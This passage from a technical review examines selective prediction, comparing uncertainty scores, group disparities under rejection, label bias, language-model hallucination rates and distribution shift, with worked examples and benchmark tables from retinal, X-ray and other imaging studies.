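Temperature scaling nearly eliminated the simple network's calibration error but hardly changed its excess AURC. The ensemble reduced excess AURC in all three networks, although part of that reduction may come from the ensemble making fewer mistakes.

Galil and colleagues had earlier found a much larger benefit from temperature scaling. They report that it consistently and greatly improved error-detection AUROC in tests of 523 networks that sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. Temperature scaling can reorder cases more when there are more classes, which may explain part of the difference. The networks also came from public collections with many different training methods, so some may have started far from their best temperature. The disagreement doesn't matter for a screening system with two classes.

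### How to compute the scores

A designer can choose among several uncertainty scores:

| Score | Computation |
|---|---|
| Highest class probability | Subtract the largest class probability from 1. |
| Entropy | Compute −Σ p log p over the class probabilities. |
| Dropout sampling | Run the model many times with randomly chosen units switched off. Average the probabilities and use their standard deviation as the score. |
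| Ensemble | Train several models from different random starting points and average their probabilities. Use their standard deviation, or the entropy of the average. |
| Test-time augmentation | Run the model on altered copies of the input, such as flipped or cropped photographs. Average the probabilities and use their standard deviation. |
| Conformal p-value | For each possible answer, find the share of held-out cases that fit their true label no better than this case fits that answer. Use the p-value of the second most plausible answer. |

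With two classes, entropy rises steadily as the highest class probability falls, so the two scores retain the same cases. With more classes, they can differ. For example, a case with probabilities 0.5, 0.5 and 0 has a lower top probability than one with 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, but it also has lower entropy. If the probabilities are calibrated, the model is wrong 50% of the time on cases like the first and 40% of the time on cases like the second, so ranking by highest class probability is better for reducing errors.

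Conformal p-values often add little to the ranking either. Suppose the model has two classes, all held-out cases form one comparison group, and a label's fit is the probability the model gives it. As the model's highest class probability rises, the p-value of the class it does not predict falls in steps. Ranking cases by this p-value therefore gives the same order as ranking them by the highest probability, except that it adds ties. Using a separate comparison group for each class can change the order.

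The standard deviation across an ensemble instead measures disagreement among its members, so it can miss noise that is reflected in every member's predictions. Suppose five models give one patient a disease probability of 0.5 each, and give another 0.99, 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.81. The standard deviation is 0 for the first patient and 0.065 for the second. Ranking by standard deviation would therefore retain the first patient before the second, even though the average probability is 0.5 for the first and 0.90 for the second. Ranking by the entropy of the averaged probabilities would retain the second patient first.

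That entropy also splits into the average entropy of the individual members, which reflects noise in the data, and the remainder, called mutual information, which reflects disagreement between members. The split can help show whether more training data might be useful, but avoiding errors requires both parts. Neither part reveals an error that all members make with confidence.

### Retinal photographs

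Jebeli and colleagues compared these methods on three eye diseases. They used RETFound-Green and DINOv2, a network pretrained on ordinary photographs. They also tested DINOv2 with a training loss intended to improve calibration. They kept the pretrained networks fixed and trained only a final layer for each disease. Dropout sampling used 50 runs, and each ensemble had five final layers.

No method was best throughout. Test-time augmentation had by far the largest effects, improving some results and worsening others. The table compares ranking cases by their highest class probability with ranking them by the standard deviation of predictions across altered copies of each input. It gives the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities, first for a single run and then for the average over the copies.

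| Disease | Network | AURC, highest class probability | AURC, augmentation | Squared error, single run | Squared error, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glaucoma | DINOv2 | 0.078 | 0.042 | 0.129 | 0.095 |
| Macular degeneration | DINOv2 | 0.126 | 0.052 | 0.156 | 0.112 |
| Macular degeneration | RETFound-Green | 0.162 | 0.072 | 0.172 | 0.118 |
| Diabetic retinopathy | DINOv2 | 0.167 | 0.184 | 0.183 | 0.182 |
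| Diabetic retinopathy | RETFound-Green | 0.153 | 0.236 | 0.175 | 0.199 |

For macular degeneration with DINOv2, augmentation raised coverage at 5% selective error from 4.7% to 57.3%. For glaucoma, it raised coverage from 43.7% to 60.8%. For diabetic retinopathy, no method reached more than 6% coverage at that error rate with any of the three configurations.

The results across diseases support the suspicion raised in the introduction that much of the benefit came from better predictions rather than from the spread between copies. AURC improved in the three rows where averaging clearly reduced the squared error and worsened in the two where it did not. With DINOv2 on diabetic retinopathy, the squared error hardly changed but AURC still got worse, so the spread was probably a worse score there than the highest class probability. A fair test would rank the averaged predictions twice, once by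 their spread and once by their highest class probability.

Poor initial calibration may also explain part of the gain. Jebeli and colleagues gave the rarer class more weight in training, which usually inflates its predicted probability. A prediction of 0.5 then no longer means that the two classes are equally likely, so the highest class probability flags the wrong cases as uncertain. The calibration error of single predictions was high for macular degeneration (0.257 with DINOv2) and glaucoma (0.171), where augmentation helped, and low for diabetic retinopathy (0.045), where it did not. Recalibrating the probability of disease might therefore have given some of the same improvement without running the model on 20 altered copies of each photograph.

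The loss intended to improve calibration instead raised the calibration error for all three diseases, to 0.350 for macular degeneration, 0.277 for glaucoma and 0.165 for diabetic retinopathy.

The standard deviation across the ensemble had a worse AURC than the highest class probability in all nine combinations of disease and configuration. This is consistent with the problem of ignoring noise, but it is weak evidence against ensembles in general. The five members shared the same fixed network and differed only in the final layer, which limited how informatively their predictions could differ. Ranking cases by the entropy of the averaged probabilities might also have worked better than using the standard deviation.

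Jebeli and colleagues recommend using conformal prediction alongside these scores. Their sets of possible answers were meant to contain the right one 90% of the time, and did so for about 86% to 95% of photographs. But these rates are averages over all photographs, including those where the set contains both "ill" and "healthy" and so cannot be wrong. Suppose 60 of 100 patients get a single answer and 40 get both. If the sets miss the truth for 10 patients, all 10 are among the 60, so a system that answers only when the set has one member has a selective error of 17% (10 of 60).

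### Better ranking with worse calibration

An ensemble can rank errors better even when its probabilities are less accurate. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* compared one network, Swin-Tiny, with the average of Swin-Tiny and TinyViT-5M on 917 images of single cells from cervical smears, 675 of them abnormal. Both networks were temperature-scaled before averaging, and both systems ranked cases by their highest class probability.

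| | Swin-Tiny | Average of two networks |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 96.6% | 97.3% |
| Calibration error | 0.0247 | 0.0339 |
| AURC | 0.0045 | 0.0022 |
| Coverage before the first error | 18.3% | 72.8% |
| Abnormal cells missed | 10 | 14 |
| Normal cells flagged | 21 | 11 |

AURC halved while the calibration error rose by more than a third. The small gain in accuracy explains little of the drop in AURC. Normalized AURC, which corrects for accuracy, is roughly 0.12 for the single network and 0.07 for the average, so the ordering itself improved. The average had the lower AURC in all five parts of the cross-validation.

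Averaging helps the ranking because a confident mistake by one network usually becomes less confident when the other gives a different answer. But it also pulls probabilities towards the middle, which hurts calibration. Both networks were originally underconfident, perhaps because the researchers trained them with softened labels. Temperature scaling corrected most of this, and averaging then brought some of it back.

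With only two classes, a designer could avoid this trade-off by fitting another temperature to the averaged probabilities. This could reduce the calibration error without changing which images the system retains.

The coverage before the first error differs most strikingly, but it is also the least reliable measure because it depends on a single image in each case. Swin-Tiny's coverage stops at 18.3% because of one confident mistake. The comparison also pools five test sets whose models had different temperatures. The average of two networks missed more abnormal cells, a drawback that AURC does not show.

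### The choice of model

The model can matter more than the method for scoring its uncertainty. *Towards Better Selective Classification* examines networks with a separate component trained to decide which cases to reject. It attributes their good results to better classifiers, and finds that ranking cases by the classifier's own class scores works better than using the separate component.

In the 2023 comparison of ImageNet networks, Galil and colleagues found that the most accurate model was not always the best for selective prediction. EfficientNet-V2-XL had higher accuracy at full coverage and a better AURC than the smaller ViT-B/32-SAM. But it could not reach 95% selective accuracy at any coverage, because too many of its most confident predictions were wrong. ViT-B/32-SAM stayed above 95% at every coverage below 50%.

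Training methods also mattered. Networks trained to imitate another network's outputs, a technique called knowledge distillation, usually had better calibration and better error ranking than comparable networks trained without it, even when the network they imitated was much worse on both measures.

A designer choosing between several trained models should therefore compare their selective error at the planned coverage before trying a more elaborate score. The highest class probability is a good starting point because it needs only one run of the model. Averaging several runs or several models is worth testing next, and the first score to try there is the averaged probabilities themselves.

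## Systematic bias: errors made with high confidence

An uncertainty score flags an error only if the model's output indicates some uncertainty, such as a probability near 0.5. A model that has learned a misleading cue may make errors with high confidence. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa et al., 2020) gives a medical example. Doctors often treat pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lung, with a chest tube, so a model trained on chest X-rays can learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. It then predicts with high confidence that patients who have fluid but no tube do not have the condition. Hospitals most need to find these patients because they may not have been diagnosed yet.

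An extreme version of this model bases its predictions only on the tube. Suppose 90% of patients with a tube have fluid and 90% of patients without one do not. The model gives a probability of 0.9 to everyone with a tube and 0.1 to everyone else. All its predictions have an uncertainty score of 0.1, and it is wrong 10% of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated. Yet it misses every patient who has fluid but no tube, and their uncertainty scores are the same as everyone else's.

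An ensemble may also fail to flag the error, because models trained on the same X-rays tend to learn the same cue and make the same wrong prediction.

Puttanawarut and colleagues list systematic bias as one reason the link between uncertainty and error weakens as coverage grows. But a system also accepts confident errors at low coverage, so bias can break the link even among the cases that seem safest.

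### Two groups

Suppose a model classifies 1,000 cases. It relies on a cue that gives the right answer for the 900 cases in group A but the wrong answer for most of the 100 in group B. The system then rejects the 125 most uncertain cases.

| | Group A | Group B | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Errors | 45 (5%) | 60 (60%) | 105 (10.5%) |
| Cases retained | 810 | 65 | 875 |
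| Errors among them | 10 (1.2%) | 50 (77%) | 60 (6.9%) |
| Error-detection AUROC | 0.86 | 0.27 | 0.67 |

The overall error rate falls by a third, which hides a rise in group B from 60% to 77%. The system rejects 25 of the 40 correct predictions in that group but only 10 of the 60 wrong ones.

The values in the last row use only two scores, retained and rejected, and count ties as half. In group B the value is well below 0.5, so wrong predictions there tend to be more certain than right ones. The overall value of 0.67 doesn't reflect this because group B is so small.

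A stricter threshold for group B would probably make matters worse, since the confident predictions in that group are the least accurate. Rejecting the whole group would cut the overall error rate to 1.2% at 81% coverage, but the system would have to identify who is in the group. In the X-ray example, group B is the patients with fluid and no tube. The system could reject everyone without a tube, but most of the people it rejected would be healthy.

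### Five datasets

Jones and colleagues looked for this pattern in five datasets with a known misleading cue. They grouped cases by the combination of true label and cue, such as blond men, and defined the worst group as the one with the lowest accuracy at full coverage. They trained standard neural networks to do well on average and ranked cases by their highest class probability.

| Dataset | Task | Misleading cue | Worst group's accuracy as coverage falls |
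|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | blond hair or not | gender | falls |
| Waterbirds | waterbird or landbird | water or land background | rises, then falls |
| CheXpert-device | fluid around the lung | tube or other support device | rises, then falls |
| CivilComments | toxic comment or not | mention of Christianity | mixed |
| MultiNLI | whether one sentence follows from another | negation words | rises slowly |

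Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as coverage fell. The worst-performing groups were often tiny. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures in Waterbirds showed a waterbird on land, and 1,387 of the 162,770 in CelebA showed a blond man. Ranking cases by dropout sampling instead gave similar but slightly worse results.

Even on MultiNLI, where rejection helped every group, the gap between groups widened. As coverage fell from full to half, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next worst. The worst group's error rate was about 1.5 times the next group's at full coverage and 5 times at half coverage.

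To judge whether rejection treats groups evenly, Jones and colleagues compare the system with a "group-agnostic reference". The reference retains the same total numbers of right and wrong predictions but picks them at random, regardless of group. In the two-group example, the system retains 815 of 895 right predictions and 60 of 105 wrong ones. The reference would retain those same shares, 91% and 57%, in each group:

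- in group A, 779 right and 26 wrong predictions, an error rate of 3.2%
- in group B, 36 right and 34 wrong predictions, an error rate of 48%.

The actual error rate in group B is 77%, so nearly all the benefit of rejection goes to group A. Jones and colleagues also found that their systems did substantially worse than the reference on the worst group.

### When rejection helps a group

The effect of rejection on a group depends on its distribution of margins. Jones and colleagues define the margin of a prediction as its confidence if it is right and minus its confidence if it is wrong. For two classes, the confidence is half the log-odds of the predicted class, which is 0 when the probability is 0.5. If F(m) is the share of a group with a margin below m, and the system retains predictions with a confidence of at least t, then

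accuracy = (1 − F(t)) / (1 − F(t) + F(−t))

Raising the confidence threshold t improves accuracy if it removes a larger fraction of the remaining wrong predictions than of the remaining right ones.

Jones and colleagues prove a rule for symmetric distributions in which the logarithm of F is concave up to the mean, a property they call left-log-concavity. Normal distributions and symmetric mixtures of two normal distributions have this property. Under the rule, accuracy keeps rising as the system rejects more cases if it is at least 50% at full coverage, and keeps falling if it is below 50%.

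Here is the rule for three groups whose margins follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1:

| Accuracy at full coverage | Accuracy at t = 1 | Accuracy at t = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 84% | 96% | 99% |
| 60% | 68% | 77% |
| 40% | 32% | 23% |

In the third group, most predictions are wrong, so the correct ones lie in the thinner tail of the distribution. A stricter cutoff removes a larger fraction of this tail than of the thicker one, which contains the wrong predictions.

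Group B in the earlier example also starts at 40% accuracy, but its accuracy falls to 23% at 65% coverage. With normally distributed margins, it would fall only to about 36%. The larger drop would require a cluster of very confident errors, which a strong misleading cue could produce.

An accuracy above 50% does not guarantee that rejection helps. The worst groups in Waterbirds and CheXpert-device were above 50%, but their accuracy rose and then fell as more cases were rejected. Their margins had a longer tail on the side of confident errors, and the 50% rule does not cover such distributions.

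A group that does gain from rejection can still gain less than the reference would give it. Near full coverage, the worst group can keep up only if

(density of borderline cases in the other groups) / (density in the worst group) ≤ (error rate in the other groups) / (error rate in the worst group)

A borderline case has a margin near 0. If the error rates are 5% and 20%, for example, borderline cases must be at least four times as dense in the worst group. This condition is hard to meet when the gap in accuracy is large.

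### Training for equal accuracy

Since rejection tends to widen existing gaps between groups, Jones and colleagues tried to close the gaps before rejecting anything. They used group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which minimizes the average training loss of whichever group has the highest loss, instead of the average over all cases.

At full coverage, the resulting models' accuracy was much more similar across groups. As coverage fell, the worst group's accuracy rose consistently, at about the same rate as the reference, although small gaps remained on Waterbirds and CheXpert-device. The method directly targets only the training loss, but the groups' margin distributions also became more alike, which explains why rejection worked more evenly across groups.

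This is good evidence that changing the model helps more than adjusting the threshold. The main limitation of group DRO is that it needs a group label for every training case, and a designer can't supply labels for a cue that nobody has noticed.

### Models with no training on the task

The problem also occurs in models that have never trained on the dataset. In *The Margin Knows the Background*, Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026) tested three vision–language models on Waterbirds. These models classify a picture by comparing it with text descriptions of the classes. The researchers either described 200 bird species and pooled the scores into two classes, or used only the words "waterbird" and "landbird". They ranked pictures by the difference between the two highest class scores.

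The table gives results at target coverages of 90% and 70%. Worst-group error is the highest error rate in any group. The coverage gap is the overall coverage minus the lowest group's coverage, in percentage points.

| Model | Descriptions | Overall error | Worst-group error | Coverage gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP | species | 12.6% → 6.9% | 30.6% → 24.0% | 6.8 → 17.9 |
| LAION CLIP | species | 10.0% → 5.0% | 30.0% → 21.4% | 13.4 → 26.6 |
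| SigLIP | species | 2.8% → 0.7% | 6.7% → 3.5% | 11.2 → 21.2 |
| OpenAI CLIP | two words | 27.9% → 24.6% | 57.2% → 60.8% | 4.8 → 12.2 |
| LAION CLIP | two words | 37.2% → 34.7% | 73.0% → 78.6% | 3.4 → 7.8 |
| SigLIP | two words | 14.6% → 10.3% | 51.2% → 52.7% | 12.3 → 25.1 |

All six rows fit the 50% rule. Worst-group error rose in the three rows where it started above 50% and fell in the three where it started below. The rise for SigLIP is small, though, and the group with the highest error may differ between the two coverages.

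Where worst-group error fell, coverage was uneven across groups. LAION CLIP, using species descriptions, answered for about 70% of all pictures but only 44% of those in one group.

To test whether the background affects confidence, Sahoo and colleagues pasted the same birds onto different backgrounds. With species descriptions, switching between land and water changed the difference between class scores 1.4 to 1.7 times as much as switching to another background of the same type. The score therefore partly measures whether the bird matches its background.

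Changing the score helped on this dataset but not on another. When Sahoo and colleagues ranked pictures by the highest class score alone, the coverage gap at a target of 80% fell from 13–22 points to 4–6 points with species descriptions, but overall error rose by about 2 points. On NICO++, a set of photographs of objects in six contexts such as grass and dim light, the same change raised error in the worst context by 5 to 7 points.

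A smaller coverage gap can also be misleading, because adding random noise to a score evens out coverage. Sahoo and colleagues compared the highest class score with noisy versions of the original score. On NICO++ with OpenAI CLIP, one noisy version did at least as well as the highest class score on both coverage gap and overall error. A designer who changes the score to treat groups more evenly should make the same comparison.

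### Bias in the labels

All these results depend on correct test labels. Suppose doctors often miss a disease in young patients, and their diagnoses supply both the training and the test labels. The model learns to classify these patients as healthy, and the test labels contain the same mistake. Each missed case then counts as a correct prediction, so the risk–coverage curve, the local error rates and the calibration can all look excellent.

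Only new labels from a better source can reveal this. Suppose the test labels show 10 errors among a model's 500 most certain predictions, a rate of 2%. Specialists re-examine a random 200 of the 500 and find the model wrong on 30. The estimated error rate is then 15%, with a 95% interval of roughly 10% to 20%.

Random mistakes in the labels are less dangerous. In *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025), a formula gives their effect on error-detection AUROC when a share p of the correctness labels is flipped at random:

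noisy AUROC = AUROC · (1 − 2p) + p

If right and wrong predictions are equally common, randomly flipping 10% of labels lowers an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.78. For a model with 90% accuracy, the same flips would lower it to about 0.67, because many of the apparent errors would be correct predictions with wrong labels. Random flips pull the AUROC of every uncertainty score towards 0.5 by the same factor, so they don't change which score looks best on a large test set.

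Systematic mistakes in grading answers can change how uncertainty scores rank, because they affect some cases more than others. Ielanskyi and colleagues showed this for language models, whose answers researchers often grade automatically. One simple uncertainty score was among the top three on 12.5% of the datasets under their reference grading method, and on 50% when they picked the method that favoured it most.

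Majority votes among annotators can also build bias into labels. In *Dealing with Disagreements*, Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) point out that annotators with relevant experience may be a small minority, so the others outvote them. The researchers trained a model on 27,665 social-media posts to predict whether each of 18 annotators would judge a post to be hate speech. Their uncertainty score for a post was the variance of the 18 predicted judgments, which can be at most 0.25.

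The uncertainty score averaged 0.049 when the majority prediction was right and 0.170 when it was wrong, but the model still made some errors with near certainty. False alarms almost always had high uncertainty, whereas missed hate speech split into an uncertain cluster and a confident one. The confident errors were therefore mostly missed hate speech, and a moderator who read only the uncertain posts would never see them. The score also can't detect a bias that all the annotators share.

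Sometimes the model is right and the label is wrong. In the group DRO experiments, accuracy on two MultiNLI groups dropped at very low coverage. Jones and colleagues inspected the 20 most confident examples from those groups and found 17 mislabelled. A good model makes few real errors in its most confident predictions, so wrong labels can account for most of the errors recorded there.

### Language models

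Language models sometimes make false or unsupported statements, known as hallucinations, with high certainty. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, found that this can happen even when a model has the correct knowledge. In *HACK* (2025), 9% to 43% of hallucinations made despite correct knowledge had high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and the certainty measure. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that training and evaluation encourage hallucinations by rewarding guessing more than admitting uncertainty. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, changed the training reward so that a confident answer gains more if right and loses more if wrong. This gave a better trade-off between risk and coverage than rewarding correctness alone.

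How well uncertainty detects hallucinations depends heavily on the task. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) compared 46 uncertainty scores on four tasks. Most scores worked moderately or well for short factual questions but were much weaker at finding statements unsupported by a supplied text. On that task with Llama-2-13B, response length had an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.69 for the best uncertainty score. A score's rank on one task was almost no help in predicting its rank on another. The study used three small, older models, the largest with 13 billion parameters, so its exact figures may not apply to current models.

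Leading models still often answer when they do not know. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2025) tests this with AA-Omniscience, a set of 6,000 questions that deducts points for wrong answers but not for admitting ignorance. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model fails to answer correctly. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy. The rate measures how often models answer when they should decline, but not how confident they are, so a separate uncertainty score might still catch some of the guesses.

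### Error and coverage by group

A designer should calculate each group's selective error and coverage at the planned threshold and compare both with their values at full coverage. If a group's error rate rises as coverage falls, the model's confident predictions for that group are unreliable. For groups whose error falls more slowly than the rest, the designer can also compare the results with the group-agnostic reference.

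The choice of groups matters as much as the calculation. The groups should combine the true label with any feature that could act as a cue, such as a medical device, a camera or a hospital. Splitting X-rays only by whether a tube is present would mix the missed patients with many more healthy ones. More generally, checks on broad groups can miss differences between smaller subgroups, according to *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026).

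Coverage alone does not show whether a model is equally reliable for every group. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) examined systems that predict how pupils will perform. At 80% coverage, the systems rejected 19% to 22% of cases for each gender, but 15% to 18% in the younger school years and 22% to 29% in the older ones. The authors do not consider this unfair, because no group had more rejections than the difficulty of its cases would explain. Confirming that the retained predictions are equally reliable would also require the error rates for each school year. In the two-group example, coverage is 90% in group A and 65% in group B, and the lower figure could look like appropriate caution with a difficult group.

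Low coverage can itself harm a group if its members wait longer for an answer or receive a worse one. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) notes that rejection can amplify existing disparities when uncertainty is concentrated in under-represented groups. Separate thresholds can control the error in each group, but they can also lower coverage. On a set of science questions, *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) eliminated violations that had occurred at a rate of 9% to 11% with a single threshold, but coverage fell by 22 to 37 percentage points.

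Error rates measured on small groups have wide margins of error. Sahoo and colleagues report a group's error rate only if the system retains at least 25 of that group's cases. Even then, 5 errors in 25 cases give a 95% interval of about 9% to 39%.

### An audit of confident cases

An audit can find problems that the group check misses because it does not rely on the existing labels or on a list of known cues. The designer draws a random sample of confident predictions, including those that match the test labels. Reviewers then relabel the cases without seeing the model's answer or the original label. They should have better information than the original annotators, such as a later diagnosis or a more accurate test, or they may repeat the same mistakes.

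If the reviewers find errors, the designer should look for what those cases have in common. A shared feature may be a misleading cue, and the designer can check other cases that have it as a new group.

If a random sample of n confident cases contains no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. A sample of 100 with no errors rules out error rates above about 3%, and a sample of 300 rules out those above about 1%. These limits apply to the average error rate across all confident cases. In the two-group example, a random sample of 300 retained cases would include only about 22 from group B, so the designer should also sample each known group separately.

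## Distribution shift: when the ranking or the threshold stops working

A selective predictor that works in one hospital may fail in another with different cameras or patients. Three things can go wrong, alone or together:

- The uncertainty score stops ranking errors.
- The score still ranks errors, but its values move, so the old threshold gives a different coverage or selective error.
- The share of ill patients changes, which alters the results even if the model treats each class exactly as before.

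Suppose a system has 70% coverage in its original hospital and then moves to three others, each with one of these problems. Each column describes 1,000 patients.

| | Original hospital | Score stops ranking errors | Score values move | More patients are ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 70% | 70% | 85% | 65% |
| Selective error | 3.1% | 10.0% | 6.0% | 4.5% |
| Error rate among rejected cases | 26.7% | 10.0% | 50.0% | 31.4% |
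| Error rate among all cases | 10.2% | 10.0% | 12.6% | 13.9% |
| Error-detection AUROC | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.76 |

When the score no longer ranks cases by how likely they are to be wrong, coverage and the overall error rate barely change, so the failure goes unnoticed until someone labels the retained cases. Their error rate has tripled and now equals that of the rejected cases, so no choice of threshold can lower it.

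When the scores change, coverage usually changes too, and a designer can detect the change in coverage without labels. In this case, the model has become overconfident, so the system retains too many cases. The rejected cases are still far more error-prone than the retained ones, so a stricter threshold would reduce the selective error again.

In the last column, the share of ill patients has doubled from 20% to 40%. The model is wrong about 10% of the ill patients it retains and 2% of the healthy ones, as in the original hospital. When the error rate within each class stays the same but the overall rate changes, the likely cause is a change in the class mix.

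### The RETINA benchmark

The RETINA benchmark for diabetic retinopathy gives a clear example of a score that stopped ranking errors. In *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks*, Band, Rudner and colleagues (2022) trained networks on 35,126 retinal photographs from the United States, then tested the networks on 42,670 more from the same source and 2,929 from India. The Indian photographs were of different patients and taken with different equipment, and many had blur, dim lighting or artefacts at the edges. A photograph counted as positive if it showed moderate disease or worse, the point at which guidelines call for an ophthalmologist.

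The researchers compared six ways of training a network, each alone and in ensembles of three. The uncertainty score was the entropy of the averaged probability. These are the results for dropout sampling, which did best on the US photographs:

| Coverage | AUROC, US | AUROC, India | Accuracy, US | Accuracy, India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.914 | 0.940 | 90.9% | 86.8% |
| 50% | 0.953 | 0.874 | 97.4% | 88.1% |
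| 30% | 0.974 | 0.653 | 98.1% | 88.2% |

The ordinary AUROC was higher on the Indian photographs than on the US ones, so it did not indicate a problem. Nearly all the methods also met the British health service's standard for automated screening (85% sensitivity and 80% specificity) on the Indian photographs, although only the dropout methods had met it on the US ones. Accuracy fell from 90.9% to 86.8%, which was only a mild warning.

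The local error rates, which follow from the accuracies in the table, show the failure most directly:

| Cases | Local error rate, US | Local error rate, India |
|---|---|---|
| Most certain 30% | 1.9% | 11.8% |
| Next 20% | 3.7% | 12.1% |
| Least certain 50% | 15.6% | 14.5% |

The model's error rate on the uncertain half of cases was about the same in India as in the United States, but on the most certain cases it was six times as high in India.

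The network also tended to give the unfamiliar Indian photographs lower uncertainty scores than the US ones. A random Indian photograph scored higher than a random US one with a probability of only 0.376. A clinic that kept the US threshold would therefore probably have seen coverage rise, and could have mistaken that for an improvement.

### Why AUROC collapsed while accuracy held

Band and colleagues attribute the fall in AUROC to the model having to reject, at low coverage, patients about whom it is both confident and correct. This cannot be the whole explanation, because accuracy did not fall, as it would have if rejecting correct predictions had raised the share of errors among the remaining cases.

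A retained set made up mostly of ill patients can produce both high accuracy and a low AUROC. Suppose 1,000 retained photographs come from 830 ill patients and 170 healthy ones. The model calls all the ill patients ill, correctly clears 52 of the healthy ones, and calls the other 118 ill, with scores no different from those of the ill patients. Accuracy is then 88.2% and AUROC is 0.65, as in the Indian data. The two differ because accuracy counts every patient equally, while AUROC gives the 170 healthy patients as much total weight as the 830 ill ones.

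The reverse case, with 830 healthy patients retained and 118 ill ones confidently missed, would give the same accuracy and AUROC but an AUPRC of only about 0.5, compared with 0.88 in the first case. Averaged over all coverages, the AUPRC of dropout sampling on the Indian photographs was 0.916. It is therefore probable that most of the retained patients were ill and that many of the confident errors were false alarms. The network may have mistaken artefacts in the photographs for signs of disease.

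The original class mix does not explain the collapse. When Band and colleagues resampled the Indian photographs to match the US proportions of each disease grade, results at low coverage improved slightly but were still much worse than in the United States. But resampling matches the mix only before rejection, so the retained set could still become lopsided, as happens under class imbalance.

### Methods that did not collapse

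Three of the twelve methods kept working on the Indian photographs. Two used mean-field variational inference (MFVI), which learns a mean and a spread for each network weight instead of a single value, and averages predictions over random draws of the weights. The third was an ensemble of Rank-1 networks, which apply the same idea to a small set of multipliers on the weights.

| Method | AUROC, US, at 100% and 30% coverage | AUROC, India, at 100%, 50% and 30% | Accuracy, India, at 100%, 50% and 30% |
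|---|---|---|---|
| Single ordinary network | 0.874, 0.949 | 0.922, 0.801, 0.554 | 86.2%, 87.6%, 85.4% |
| Ensemble of three | 0.903, 0.950 | 0.942, 0.912, 0.674 | 87.5%, 92.4%, 90.1% |
| MFVI | 0.833, 0.882 | 0.914, 0.938, 0.930 | 84.1%, 92.1%, 92.7% |
| MFVI ensemble | 0.854, 0.892 | 0.932, 0.949, 0.942 | 87.0%, 93.7%, 94.0% |
| Rank-1 ensemble | 0.895, 0.916 | 0.941, 0.949, 0.924 | 88.3%, 93.5%, 93.8% |

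These were also the three methods whose uncertainty fell least on the Indian photographs. The probability that an Indian photograph had the higher uncertainty score was 0.49 to 0.52 for these methods and at most 0.44 for the other nine. A method's uncertainty may not need to rise on unfamiliar photographs, as long as it does not fall.

MFVI was among the weakest methods on the US data, with an AUROC of 0.882 at 30% coverage, compared with 0.974 for dropout sampling. A designer with only that data would have had no reason to choose it.

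### A shift in severity

Rejection still improved accuracy in the benchmark's other test, which changed the severity of the disease. Band and colleagues trained networks on photographs showing at most moderate retinopathy and tested them on 3,524 photographs showing severe or proliferative disease. Every test case was positive, so AUROC is undefined and accuracy is the share of cases the model detects. With dropout sampling, accuracy rose from 86.4% at full coverage to 99.5% at half coverage and 100% at 30% coverage. With a single ordinary network, it rose from 74.4% to 93.2% and then 98.6% at the same coverage levels.

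Severe retinopathy has many of the same signs as moderate retinopathy, but stronger, so the shift mostly moves a patient's score further in the right direction. The results also fit Jones and colleagues' rule that rejection tends to help a group whose accuracy starts above 50%. The two methods with the lowest starting accuracy, 52.0% and 54.4%, reached only 63.9% and 60.6% at 30% coverage.

However, some methods, including the single ordinary network and MFVI, missed many severe cases and assigned them low uncertainty. MFVI had performed well under the change of country, so its robustness to that shift did not extend to this one.

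### How far the ranking decays

The ranking often weakens gradually as a shift grows. Rabanser and Papernot found that the more they distorted artificial data, the further selective accuracy fell below that of a perfect ordering. They also tested a cancer detector on tissue images from a different hospital system.

*Assessing Calibration of Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026) measured how much accuracy improved when models rejected their least confident 10% of predictions on satellite images. The gain shrank to zero as the researchers distorted the images more severely, and for the most overconfident models, rejecting those predictions lowered accuracy.

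In the endoscopy study described earlier, the uncertainty ranking still worked after a large shift. *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* used 6,746 images of the digestive tract. The researchers trained five networks on the 837 images with the most common resolution and tested them on the other 5,909. AUROC was 0.723, compared with 0.994 when they split the same images at random. Yet accuracy rose as coverage fell, from 0.683 on all images to 0.727 on the most certain three quarters, 0.775 on the most certain half and 0.852 on the most certain quarter. The error rates in the four quarters, from most to least certain, were therefore about 15%, 30%, 37% and 45%.

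The score ranked errors, but the most certain quarter of cases was much less reliable than with a random split, where the model had made no errors in that quarter. Most of the gain at 25% coverage came from higher specificity rather than from finding more of the abnormal images.

The ranking may have kept working because many of the difficult images were ambiguous to the model. Its uncertainty was highest for ulcerative colitis, whose mild grades differ only subtly from healthy tissue, and much lower for polyps and severe inflammation of the oesophagus.

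The study probably overstates the effect of resolution. The random split left about 5,400 images for training and validation, more than six times as many as the resolution split, so some of the drop in AUROC may come from having less data. The researchers argue that a shortage of data would not have reduced sensitivity so much while specificity held up. Training the same networks on 837 images drawn at random from all resolutions would be a more convincing test.

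### Old thresholds on new thyroid images

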